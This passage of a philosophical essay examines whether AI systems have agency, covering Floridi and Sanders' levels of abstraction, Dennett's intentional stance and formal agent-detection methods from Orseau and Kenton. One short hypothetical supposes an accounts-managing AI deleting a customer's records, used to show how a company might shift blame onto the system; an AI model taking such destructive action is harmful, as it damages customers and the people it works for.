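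The claim that agency is independent of intelligence means only that neither is part of the other's definition. They could still be closely connected in practice. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, argues that agency is central to the development of intelligence in natural and artificial systems. This connection does little to support the critic's objection, because if creatures became intelligent partly by acting, some of them presumably acted before they were very intelligent.

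### The person at the keyboard

Van Lier accepts that a language model can generate text without understanding it, but objects that it does not produce *meaningful* text by itself. Someone has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and know what to correct, as Floridi himself tells his readers to do. She therefore regards producing text as the joint act of an agent made up of a person and a language model. This agent has intelligence because the person understands what is going on.

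Van Lier takes the idea of a collaborative agent from Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. In his model, the partners are unequal because the machine works under human supervision and authority. She thinks a user and a chatbot are a paradigm case of such a partnership.

The description fits much of what people do with chatbots, but it doesn't refute Floridi. A pair can include an intelligent member without each member's contribution requiring intelligence. A shepherd and a sheepdog herd sheep together under the shepherd's authority, and the dog does its share of the herding even though, unlike the shepherd, it can't plan next week's grazing. Van Lier herself allows that language models are agents of a sort, as non-autonomous components of a collaborative agent. She has therefore accepted that there are agents without intelligence, unless a component counts as intelligent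 because the whole is.

Someone could defend her by saying that the language model's part of the work is not an action until a person makes something of it, and that text nobody reads is like marks left on a beach by the tide. But this changes the objection from the claim that intelligence is still present to the claim that the language model does not act. That second claim needs an argument about what acting is, such as the one about reasons.

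The objection is also weaker when the user does less. Van Lier wrote in 2023 about chatbots that replied to one prompt at a time. Programs built around language models can now work for hours on a single instruction, searching, writing code and correcting their own mistakes. A person still sets the task and may check the result, so the work is partly collaborative, but no one supervises most of the steps in between.

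People are also involved before anyone types a prompt. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, agrees with sociologists of science who would object to Floridi's slogan because ChatGPT is not a free-standing system. On this view, the agency belongs to the whole arrangement in which people build and use ChatGPT. Menace relies on its operator's intelligence to know who won and reward the right beads, but a simple mechanism could recognise three in a row and adjust the beads instead, and Menace would learn just as well. The people who rated ChatGPT's replies were harder to replace because they had to understand what they read, but it does not follow that the system they trained also understands, or needs to.

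Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is located in individuals. They think it emerges from social interactions. They also warn that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because people may then blame the models instead of the companies. That warning is worth taking seriously whichever theory of agency is right. But their theory does not favour van Lier over Floridi. If agency is not located in individuals, it is located in neither the user nor the chatbot, so we cannot say that the user has it and the chatbot lacks it.

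Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. She says that on his account any system that transforms its environment in some way is an agent, including an earthquake, so "agent" means little more than "cause". Any further distinction then has to come from an adjective, as in "rational agent" or "moral agent".

But the passage she quotes describes a level that Floridi and Sanders reject because it does not separate Jan from an earthquake, so her objection as stated does not apply to their criteria. She could repair it by citing a traffic light that learns from the traffic, which the criteria do count as an agent. Many people would say that this is still too broad. Whether it is depends on what we want to use the word "agent" for.

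Van Lier's own, narrower notion of agency draws on Helen Steward, who holds that an agent must be able to *settle* things. An animal has to eat, but it can settle when and how fast to eat, and which route to take to its food. Van Lier adds that an agent's behaviour follows stable patterns but can always diverge from them. Following Edmund Husserl, she calls this indeterminate determinability. The patterns depend on what kind of thing the agent is, its environment and its personal history. She thinks one can argue either way about whether language models meet this standard, and asks, for example, whether they can choose not to respond.

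Van Lier's conditions for agency do not include understanding. Steward thinks that much of the animal kingdom can settle things, and van Lier follows Steward in counting animals as agents. So van Lier disagrees with Floridi about how much agency requires, but her definition does not obviously include intelligence either.

### Two claims about intelligence

"Agency without intelligence" combines two claims. The first is that the concept of agency does not include intelligence, so something can act without understanding, reasoning or intending anything. Because this claim is about a concept, we can test it with any example, including paramecia and matchboxes. The second is that present AI systems have no intelligence, which can become false when somebody builds a better machine.

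In 2023, Floridi supported the second claim partly by pointing to language models' mistakes. ChatGPT gave a foolish answer when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, although the question contains the name. He also noted that language models invented references, made errors in simple mathematics and failed at trivial inferences. Google's chatbot Bard had just given incorrect information in a demonstration, which cost Google over $100 billion in stock market value.

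Most of this evidence is now out of date. The leading models of 2026 can solve research-level problems in mathematics and easily answer a question about Laura's mother. Floridi partly expected this, since he described the mistake about Laura in the past tense and remarked that the models keep learning. The problem of invented references has lasted longer, but people also misremember their sources, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing.

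Floridi has not changed his mind, but his later argument relies less on mistakes. In a 2025 interview with Public Seminar, he compared a person washing dishes with a dishwasher. Someone who finds the dishes clean can't tell which washed them, so Floridi concludes that we can infer nothing about a process from its successful outcome. He also imagines an AI system that assembles a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *The School of Athens*. Observers see sky and figures appear and assume that the system knows what it is depicting. But the system works from the other side, where the pieces are blank, and has only been fitting shapes together.

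The first comparison proves less than Floridi wants, because outcomes are often evidence about the process that produced them. A melted plastic lid among the clean dishes suggests that someone used a dishwasher. If outcomes were never evidence about a process, ChatGPT's mistakes in 2023 would not have been evidence either. It is reasonable to treat both successes and failures as evidence, with their strength depending on how likely they would be without understanding. Success with an unfamiliar problem is stronger evidence of understanding than success with one that appears, with its answer, in many textbooks.

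The puzzle clearly describes what it would be to succeed without understanding. It doesn't show that language models succeed this way, because Floridi stipulates that the pieces are blank. Researchers have to study a language model to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to mothers and daughters, or only to the words.

None of this affects the first claim. If future models understood everything they said, they would be intelligent agents, but the paramecium would still swim without understanding anything. Understanding does not become part of what it is to be an agent just because some agents have it. Refuting the first claim would require showing that nothing acts without understanding. The best attempt to show this is the argument about reasons, which does not depend on how good chatbots are.

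A sceptic who argues that AI lacks agency because it lacks intelligence must assume both that agency requires intelligence and that AI has none. The first premise was always the more doubtful, and recent progress in AI has made the second harder to defend, at least on the grounds Floridi gave in 2023.

The second premise also needs a stated level of abstraction, for the same reason that "AI has agency" does. In the interview, Floridi says there is no single definition of intelligence and that he has counted more than twenty kinds, including musical, social and mathematical intelligence. Suppose our level includes only questions about family relationships and their answers, and we call a system intelligent at this level if it answers as well as a typical adult. Judging by the example of Laura's mother, ChatGPT failed this test in January 2023, and later models pass it. Those later models might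 fail at a level that also includes how a system arrives at its answers.

This explains how Floridi can describe AI as agency without intelligence while Barandiaran suggested almost the opposite, that it is intelligence without agency. They may well mean different things by both words. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces a lecture by Floridi, indicates that he denies AI "any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". But to meet the standard that he and Sanders set for agency, he would also have to say which observables represent understanding and what values they can take. When critics objected that agents must have intentions, Floridi and Sanders replied that an analysis should rely on what is observable at a stated level, not on psychological speculation. Saying that a machine has no understanding, without stating such a level, is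 also psychological speculation.

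## Does the answer depend too much on who is looking?

If people may choose the level of abstraction, they can perhaps also choose whether a machine is an agent. A company could pick one level when it advertises its product and another when the product causes damage. Two of Floridi and Sanders' own examples suggest this worry is serious.

### A pendulum and a rock

In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders describe a swinging pendulum at three levels. The first leaves out gravity and air resistance, and the pendulum appears autonomous because it moves with nothing to prompt it. If we add air resistance, they say, it becomes adaptive. If we also observe the whistling sound it makes in the air, it becomes interactive. They don't say whether it is now an agent, but gravity is still left out, so it seems to keep its autonomy and meet all three criteria. Whether the pendulum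 is an agent therefore appears to depend on whether we observe its sound.

Floridi and Sanders could avoid this result, because air resistance doesn't really make a pendulum adaptable. Suppose each swing is 2% shorter than the one before. If A_n is the width of the nth swing, then

A_(n+1) = 0.98 × A_n

If the pendulum swings 10 centimetres, its next swing is 9.8 centimetres, the one after that is about 9.6, and so on, always by the same rule. When Floridi and Sanders discussed Menace, the matchbox machine, they did not count a change as adaptation if it followed from the system's state by a fixed procedure. By that standard, the pendulum is not adaptable.

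Correcting this example doesn't help much, because a slightly different pendulum does qualify. Suppose children push a museum pendulum all day, and over the years their pushes wear down its pivot, so that its swings die away faster. At a level that includes the pushes and the swings, but not gravity or the condition of the pivot, this pendulum responds to pushes, keeps moving without them, and gradually comes to follow a different rule because of them.

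Even a rock can qualify as an agent. Suppose we observe only the sunlight falling on a rock and its surface temperature over several centuries. The rock is interactive because it warms up in the sun. It is autonomous because it sometimes cools for no apparent reason, since we don't observe the wind. If centuries of heating and cooling crack its surface, the same sunlight will warm it differently, so the rock is also adaptable, since we don't observe the cracks either. This is a bizarre way to describe a rock, but the definition of a level allows it.

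Almost anything that changes is therefore an agent at some level. This is a sharper version of van Lier's complaint that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* acknowledges that counting artificial systems as agents is a drawback of its approach, but the drawback seems greater if rocks count too.

The rock example shows that "this chatbot is an agent at some level" is hardly worth saying, but claims about a stated level can still be informative. At the level of its latest message and reply, a chatbot without a timer is not an agent, but the same chatbot with a timer can be, and this is a real difference between the two systems. So the claim that AI has agency may mean almost nothing if no level is named, and the claim that AI has no agency at any level is almost certainly wrong.

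### Revealing the code

The second example is a computer program that learns. Floridi and Sanders say that, at a level that includes its exchanges with its surroundings, the program appears interactive, autonomous and adaptive, so it is an agent. At a level that includes the code, they say, the program is "simply following rules", so it is neither adaptive nor an agent. They associate the first level with commercial software, whose users cannot see the code, and the second with open-source software.

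On Floridi and Sanders' account, publishing a program's code does not change whether the program is an agent. Both before and after publication, it is an agent at the level of description that leaves out the code and not at the level that includes it. Even a user who has read every line can still describe the program by its inputs and outputs alone. Strictly speaking, then, the answer depends on the description, not on who is looking or how much they know.

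It is still surprising that a more detailed description should remove the program's agency. We can see why it does by writing the example down. Let s be the part of the program's state that its users observe, i the input, and w the stored numbers that they don't observe. The program's next observable state is

s′ = T_w(s, i)

where T_w is the rule that the program follows when its stored numbers are w. The program learns by changing these numbers according to some procedure L, so that

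w′ = L(w, s, i)

From then on, the program follows T_w′ instead of T_w, and its users find that its rule has changed. But someone whose level also includes w can describe everything with one rule:

U(s, w, i) = (T_w(s, i), L(w, s, i))

The rule U never changes, even if chance plays a part in what the program does and U gives probabilities instead of a definite result.

This reasoning applies to any system that learns by a fixed procedure, not just computers. Such a system is not adaptable at a level that includes everything the procedure changes.

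### What if we knew everything about the brain?

A human brain may be a system of this kind. Let s be what a person visibly does, and let w be everything in her brain that affects it, including the strengths of her neural connections. If w changes according to fixed laws, the person is not adaptable at a level that includes w, so she is not an agent at that level. A complete description of her brain would have the same effect as revealing a program's code.

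Some philosophers would agree that certain facts about the brain could rule out agency. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), Helen Steward holds that "agency itself is incompatible with determinism", the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. She thinks even the simplest animal agents could not exist in a deterministic world. But philosophers who hold such views mostly start from the premise that people do act, and conclude that determinism is false.

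Even if they are right, this doesn't make people adaptable at the most detailed level. The laws that govern a brain could involve chance and still never change, in which case one fixed rule would cover all of a person's learning. Steward's requirement therefore differs from the criterion of adaptability, and a system could meet one without the other.

A better reply is that people who ask whether someone acts aren't asking about a level that includes every neuron. If a woman waves to a friend and a neuroscientist then explains exactly how her brain produced the wave, she has still waved. On Floridi and Sanders' account, she remains an agent at the level of what people can ordinarily see her do, however much neuroscientists discover.

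But the same reply can be made for the program. Someone who says that a program can't be an agent because it only follows its code needs to explain why the code counts against the program when the laws of neuroscience don't count against the woman. There may be a relevant difference, for instance that she understands what she is doing and the program doesn't. In that case, the program's lack of understanding is what counts against it, and its code is at most evidence of that lack.

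### Designers, users and blame

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, the computer ethicists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) object that the level that includes the code matters more than Floridi and Sanders allow. They distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's. They suppose that a table controls the program, and consider a table that the program cannot modify, one that it can modify, and one that it can modify fully.

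They argue that if the table is unmodifiable, the designer's view shows a difference between the program and a human agent, so the program is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They also consider a program with a fully modifiable table that is capable of learning* and intentionality* (the asterisks presumably distinguish these from the human capacities) and that meets Floridi and Sanders' conditions for moral agency. They say that even this program's designer retains strong moral responsibility.

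The first of these arguments doesn't refute the specification of agency. Floridi and Sanders already agree that a program that follows a fixed rule is not adaptable at a level that includes the rule. They disagree with Grodzinsky and colleagues about which level to use when we ask whether a program is a *moral* agent. The designer's view is reasonable if we want to know whom to hold responsible, because somebody chose what went into the table. Nobody chose the wiring of a human brain in that way, so people and programs differ here, even if both follow fixed rules at some level.

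The argument about fully modifiable tables doesn't refute the specification either, since a program can be an agent while its designer remains responsible for it. A man who trains his dog to attack strangers is responsible for the bites, even though the dog is an agent. The argument does count against using the specification to excuse designers.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf evidently regard the method of abstraction as useful. Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, reports that in a later chapter they add a third level, society's perspective, because artificial agents affect people other than their users. They then apply Floridi's ethics to cloud and quantum computing and conclude that it could meet the new challenges.

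The same volume contains a more hostile chapter, Lucas's *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012). Lucas criticises interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, as well as the examples, which he calls "particularly problematic". He also denies that any natural levels of abstraction exist, and concludes that Floridi and Sanders' level is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality naturally. According to Demir, Floridi thinks the chapter rests on serious misunderstandings and is beyond repair, although Demir himself considers it a valuable prompt to re-examine Floridi's arguments.

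Lucas's conclusion is about morality, so one can accept it and still use the three criteria to say what an agent is. His criticisms of the criteria themselves, if correct, would apply to agency too. Some of the examples are faulty, as the pendulum shows, but people can misapply a clear criterion. We could tell that the pendulum example was mistaken only because the criterion of adaptability is clear enough to check.

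His denial that there are natural levels is more damaging. If he is right, Floridi and Sanders can't exclude the strange description of the rock by saying that only natural levels count, and they need some other reason to prefer one level to another.

### Ranking the levels

Floridi and Sanders say that their method allows many descriptions "without falling into relativism", and they deny that "anything goes" once someone has stated a level of abstraction. We can compare levels by how well they fit with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet the need for explanation and prediction.

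Their example of wine shows how a purpose can favour one level over another. Someone who evaluates a wine needs observables such as its colour, sweetness and acidity. Someone who orders wine needs the maker, vintage, supplier and price, and someone who stores it needs to know when to drink it and how many bottles are left. People who prefer different wines can agree that the level for tasting is no use for ordering, and they can do so without deciding what wine really is.

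This reply works well for the pendulum. Suppose we want to explain how long each swing takes. For small swings, the time is approximately

2π × √(l/g)

where l is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.0 seconds to swing there and back on the Earth and about 4.9 seconds on the Moon. At a level that leaves out gravity, we can record that the pendulum is slower on the Moon but can't explain why. The level that includes gravity is therefore better for this purpose. If we treat gravity as an input from outside, the pendulum is not autonomous at that level, and so it is not an agent. We have ranked the two levels without assuming anything about agents.

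The reply is less decisive about the learning program. Suppose the program sorts email, and its user wants to know whether it will stop hiding messages from her dentist if she keeps moving them back to her inbox. She can find out by watching what the program does after she moves them, and the code would probably only confuse her. A programmer who wants to know why the program hides every message that contains a comma needs the code. Each level is therefore best for a different purpose, and the program is an agent only at the user's level.

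We can make either ranking without assuming what an agent is, but the rankings don't determine which level to use when someone simply asks whether the program acts. If she wants to know whether it is *really* an agent, we need to know what agency is before we can choose the level that serves her purpose. Floridi and Sanders relied on a prior judgement of this sort when they rejected the level at which Jan is no different from an earthquake.

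One could always use the level that allows the best predictions. If we ignore how hard the predictions are to make, this favours the most detailed level, since anything one can predict from the user's observations can also be predicted from those observations plus the code. At that level, however, nothing that learns by fixed laws is adaptable, possibly including people. If we also consider how hard the predictions are, less detailed levels are often better, since few people could predict a language model's reply by reading its billions of weights. But then the choice of level depends partly on who is looking, because some observers can make harder predictions than others.

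So Floridi and Sanders can answer the charge that any level is as good as another, because their method often gives a reason to prefer one level once someone has stated a purpose. They can't show that one level is correct for every purpose, and they don't claim to. In the same paper they advise readers, "do not ask absolute questions, for they just create an absolute mess". That is sound advice for someone with a practical purpose, but it will disappoint anyone who thinks that whether a system acts, like whether it weighs more than a kilogram, doesn't depend on the purpose of the person asking.

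### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), almost all of them at Google DeepMind, reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. They don't cite Floridi and Sanders, and they start from a more demanding definition, taken mostly from Barandiaran and two co-authors. On this definition, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each of these properties depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

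The argument about boundaries begins with an example from Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on what she is doing, we may count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Similarly, if a program uses a neural network to process its observations, we can draw the boundary around the whole network, or only around its last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. Mathematical facts about the agent, including which strategy is best for it, can change with the boundary.

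Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by comparing a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The wall's movement starts outside the wall, while the bird's seems to start in the bird. Zachary Kenton and colleagues have developed a way to discover agents in a causal model, which describes which variables affect which. They acknowledge that the result depends on the variables in the model. The method may find an agent with one reasonable set of variables and none with another.

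Goals raise a harder problem, because we can describe anything that produces outputs as if it had one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem. Researchers sometimes try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour by asking which rewards the behaviour would maximise. If every outcome has a reward of zero, no behaviour can earn more than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. We can therefore never rule out, from behaviour alone, that the system cares about nothing. To say that a system has a meaningful goal, we need some further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help explain what the system does.

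Finally, whether a program is adaptive depends on which changes count as adaptation. A program with a fixed table that assigns an action to each input is adaptive if any change in its output counts, because it does different things in different situations, but not if only a change in the table counts. Abel and colleagues cite Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

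These arguments show that we have to make several choices before we can decide whether a system is an agent, but the answer depends on those choices in different ways. Changing the boundary changes which system we are talking about, and a person and a person with a stick naturally have different properties. Abel and colleagues notice this, and reply that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. Changing what counts as adaptation changes what we mean by the word, and almost any claim depends on what its words mean. For example, a man's height is the same whether "tall" means over six feet or over seven, even though the definition affects whether he counts as tall.

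Floridi and Sanders separate these matters better. They first define adaptability as a change in the rule, then keep that definition fixed while asking how the result varies with the observables. The result still varies, as the email program shows, so it depends on the description even when the word is used in only one sense.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their arguments support. Two frames can both be possible without being equally good. Abel and colleagues think it may be better not to view the wall as the source of its fall, because the energy came from the wrecking ball and its operator. And although behaviour alone doesn't determine a system's goal, experiments that intervene on the system, or a study of its internal workings, might do so.

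They acknowledge that they haven't given a mathematical definition of a frame or a formal proof of their claim, though they suspect that the materials for both already exist. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One candidate, drawn from Dennett's intentional stance, is to choose the frame with the most power to predict or explain. This is close to Floridi and Sanders' way of ranking levels, and it leaves the same question open, since people want to predict and explain different things.

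Physicists have gone further with frames of reference because they can translate between them. Anyone who knows a train's speed and how fast a passenger is walking along it can work out her speed relative to the ground. We can sometimes do something similar for agency. A programmer who knows the email program's code and stored numbers can work out that it will seem adaptable to a user who sees neither. But nobody yet has a general way to translate between frames for all four properties that Abel and colleagues describe.

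### Shifting levels in the middle of an argument

Suppose that an AI system which manages a company's accounts deletes a customer's records. The company shows that the system is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at the level at which customers use it, and then argues:

1. The system is an agent.
2. Agents are to blame for the harm they do.
3. So the system is to blame for the loss of the records.

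The first premise is true at the level the company chose. The second is plausible only if "agent" means someone who can understand what she is doing and whom we could have expected to do better. The museum pendulum is also an agent in the sense used in the first premise, and nobody would blame it for hitting a child. The conclusion would follow only if the company showed that its system was an agent at a stricter level that included understanding.

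Floridi and Sanders say that stating the level protects us against mistakes of this sort, which they compare to what Aristotle described as shifting from one genus to another and to what Gilbert Ryle called category mistakes. Floridi later added Kant's antinomies to the comparison. These are pairs of contradictory claims about the world that seem equally provable by reason.

Floridi and Sanders don't make the company's mistake, since they don't hold every moral agent responsible for what it does. But most people use "moral agent" for someone they can hold responsible, so a reader who remembers only that programs can be moral agents may well blame the program and excuse the people who designed and sold it. It would be safer to say that the program caused the harm, and then ask separately who is to blame.

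People who deny that AI has agency can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. A hospital manager might reason that a diagnostic program understands nothing, so it is not an agent and will keep treating similar cases as it did when her staff tested it in January. She has denied agency at a strict level, but her conclusion requires that the program not be adaptable at the level of the test, which included only patients' details and the program's recommendations. If the program learns from each new patient, it may recommend something quite different for similar cases by June, even if it still understands nothing.

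## Do other explicit definitions of agency work better?

Floridi and Sanders' three criteria don't mention goals, which is partly why even a rock can meet them if someone describes it strangely enough. Several other definitions make goals central and are still explicit enough to apply to a machine. They differ on what it takes for a machine to have a goal and how much rationality or intelligence this involves.

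### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett examined systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. You could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and use the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do. You could also take the design stance and work through its program, assuming that nothing is broken. Both would take far too long. It is much quicker to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then looking for its best move.

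The method works only if the computer plays reasonably well. Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's remark that someone who takes this stance assumes "the rationality of the design or programming" and the absence of malfunction. So Dennett's definition involves rationality, but only in the sense that the computer tends to do what would serve its goals, given its information. Whether the definition also involves intelligence depends on what beliefs are. On Dennett's view, a chess program can have beliefs without understanding chess in any richer sense, but a realist about beliefs may deny that it has any.

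People can describe almost anything as having beliefs, even a light switch. Dennett's test is whether doing so reveals patterns we would otherwise miss. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University web page, quotes from his story in which a Martian who predicts people's movements from physics alone competes with an Earthling. The Earthling hears a woman on the phone ask her husband to bring home some wine, and predicts that a car will soon arrive with a bottle in it. This looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how the Earthling knew the man who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

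Dennett thinks such patterns really exist, a position he calls "mild realism" in *Real Patterns* (1991). This helps with a problem in Wooldridge and Jennings's proposal, which implies that a machine might stop being an agent once an engineer understood it. If the pattern is real, it remains after the engineer learns how the machine works, and she could miss it by thinking only about the circuits.

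Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. We might say it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees Fahrenheit, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter condition, that the stance should reveal a unity in the behaviour that a mechanical description does not. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing that all these activities share and the rest of the animal's behaviour lacks, but "it wants food" covers them all. A thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so attributing a desire to it unifies nothing further. This is a better reason for treating cats and thermostats differently than the vague idea that cats are more complicated.

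It is less clear whether language models count as agents under Dennett's intentional stance. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that the stance is the best available tool for explaining their behaviour. Semler thinks next-word prediction explains it better. Both agree that we should accept the better explanation, but Dennett doesn't provide a way to measure which one is better.

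### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. We can describe a system as a device, by stating directly how it responds to its inputs, or as an agent, by stating a goal and assuming that the system usually chooses well in pursuing it. Each description assigns probabilities to the things the system might do. After watching the system, we can calculate which description gave a higher probability to what it did.

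They begin with three informal examples. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third is the policy network of AlphaGo, the part of the Go-playing program that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

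Orseau and colleagues ran experiments with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible moves, so the device could follow any of 4^24, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it usually takes an optimal step towards it but sometimes makes mistakes. Orseau and colleagues therefore assume that agents are roughly rational, but nothing about how an agent works inside.

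Let D be the probability of the observed moves if the triangle is a device, averaged over the possible rules, and let G be their probability if it is an agent, averaged over the possible goals and rates of mistakes. If we start by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, Bayes's theorem gives

P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

In one experiment the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. G was about 12 in a million and D about 13 in a billion. (Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithms, 11.31 and 18.16.) Both numbers are small because any particular series of moves is unlikely, but only their ratio matters, and it is about 940 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 99.9%. Someone who started by giving this a 1% chance would end at about 90%.

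When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favored the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. In another experiment, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route took 36. The odds still favored the agent hypothesis by about 98,000 to one, so a system can be quite inefficient and still count as an agent.

The method compares two explanations, and both may be poor. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although both hypotheses predicted its moves poorly. The result also depends on which hypotheses we include. In one experiment the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. If the agent hypothesis allows the goal to change, the method strongly favours it. If the agent must keep the same goal throughout, the method favours the device hypothesis for the same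 moves.

Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, describing their definition as relative and their probabilities as subjective because observers differ in knowledge and computing power. With unlimited computing power, an observer could describe any agent as a device that contains a goal-seeking program. This description would be longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, however much behaviour one observed. They suggest limiting this effect by penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. Observers with faster computers might therefore see fewer agents, so the definition depends on the observer in a way that Floridi and Sanders' does not.

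### Rewiring the heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. They think it may wrongly classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock is ideal for stopping the water even though it isn't trying to. The example is not very convincing, since we can predict the rock's behaviour perfectly well by assuming that it stays where it is, without giving it a goal. But they are right that a system can accidentally do what would best serve a goal, and that we may not be able to tell this from its behaviour in normal conditions.

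"Discovering Agents" (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe doesn't fit, because it would be the same if the pipe were wider.

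Under this definition, a thermostat that turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off otherwise is not an agent, because it never changes its rule. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on at 18 degrees and keeps it on as the room gets colder.

The result changes if we count the designers as part of the system. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a thermostat that turns it on *above* 19 degrees. The thermostat together with the process that created it would have had a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent. They consider this important because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

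But by the same reasoning, a chair together with its designers is also an agent, because the designers would have made chairs differently if our knees bent the other way. We already knew that the designers are agents, and that is the natural explanation for this result.

Including the creation process is more informative when much of that process is automatic. Reinforcement learning would usually produce a different policy if actions had different effects, so Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, so it no longer adapts and is generally not an agent by itself. A trained system that could take in information about a change in what its actions do, and adjust, would be an exception. By the causal definition, AlphaGo's policy network is not an agent without its training, although Orseau and colleagues use it as an example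 of a system that strongly invites the intentional stance. If someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still play for more.

One rival to the formal definition in *Discovering Agents* ignores how a system was created. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses partially observable Markov decision processes, which are mathematical problems in which one has to choose actions without seeing the full state of the world. The idea is to look for a consistent way of interpreting a machine's internal states as beliefs about such a problem, and the machine as solving it. This approach avoids the difficulty about chairs, but oddly, even a machine with no outputs, which can't influence anything, can have a consistent interpretation on which it influences the world.

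### What the mouse wants

Kenton and colleagues also explain how experiments could reveal what an agent wants. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. There is ice on the ground, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite one otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

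0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the two chances are reversed and the mouse should go left. The mouse should also go left if the cheese were back in its original place but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the side it didn't choose.

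The mouse therefore responds to changes in the ice as well as in the cheese. To find out which it cares about for its own sake, the experimenter can give it cheese regardless of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice of direction have no effect on anything. If its policy still changed whenever the cheese moved, the change would be a reaction, not something it did to get the cheese.

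Something can change its rules without passing these tests. A stiff door hinge, for example, loosens with use, so it meets Floridi and Sanders' criterion of adaptability at some levels of abstraction. It fails the tests because the same number of pushes would loosen it just as much whatever was on the other side of the door.

Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't seem to require intelligence. They say that agents are moved by reasons and that the mouse must be "aware" of the changes, but they explain that it could become aware by learning from repeated trials. Menace, the matchbox machine that plays noughts and crosses, could learn in the same way. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, and the operator rewarded Menace for winning under the new rules, it would gradually learn to avoid three in a row. It would therefore be an agent under the causal definition, provided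 that we count the operator's work with the beads as part of the system. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition under the name "functional agency", to make clear that it concerns how a system functions and not whether it has experiences.

Adapting to many different changes may require something closer to intelligence. In an experiment in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), a simulated doctor adjusts its treatments when its patients' diseases change, for instance when one disease is cured. An algorithm could work out from these adjustments alone how likely the diseases were and how they were causally related. It recovered the causal relations with high accuracy even when the doctor's choices were somewhat worse than the best available. So a system that responds well to a wide range of changes seems to need a lot of information about causes and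 effects. But the causal definition doesn't require a system to adapt to a wide range of changes, and Menace needs very little information.

Kenton and colleagues also rely on rationality when they prove that their procedure identifies exactly the right agents. The proof assumes that every agent maximises expected utility, which means that it always does what is best for its goals on average. Neither people nor mice do this. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure will still find an agent's decisions, but it may also find agents where there are none.

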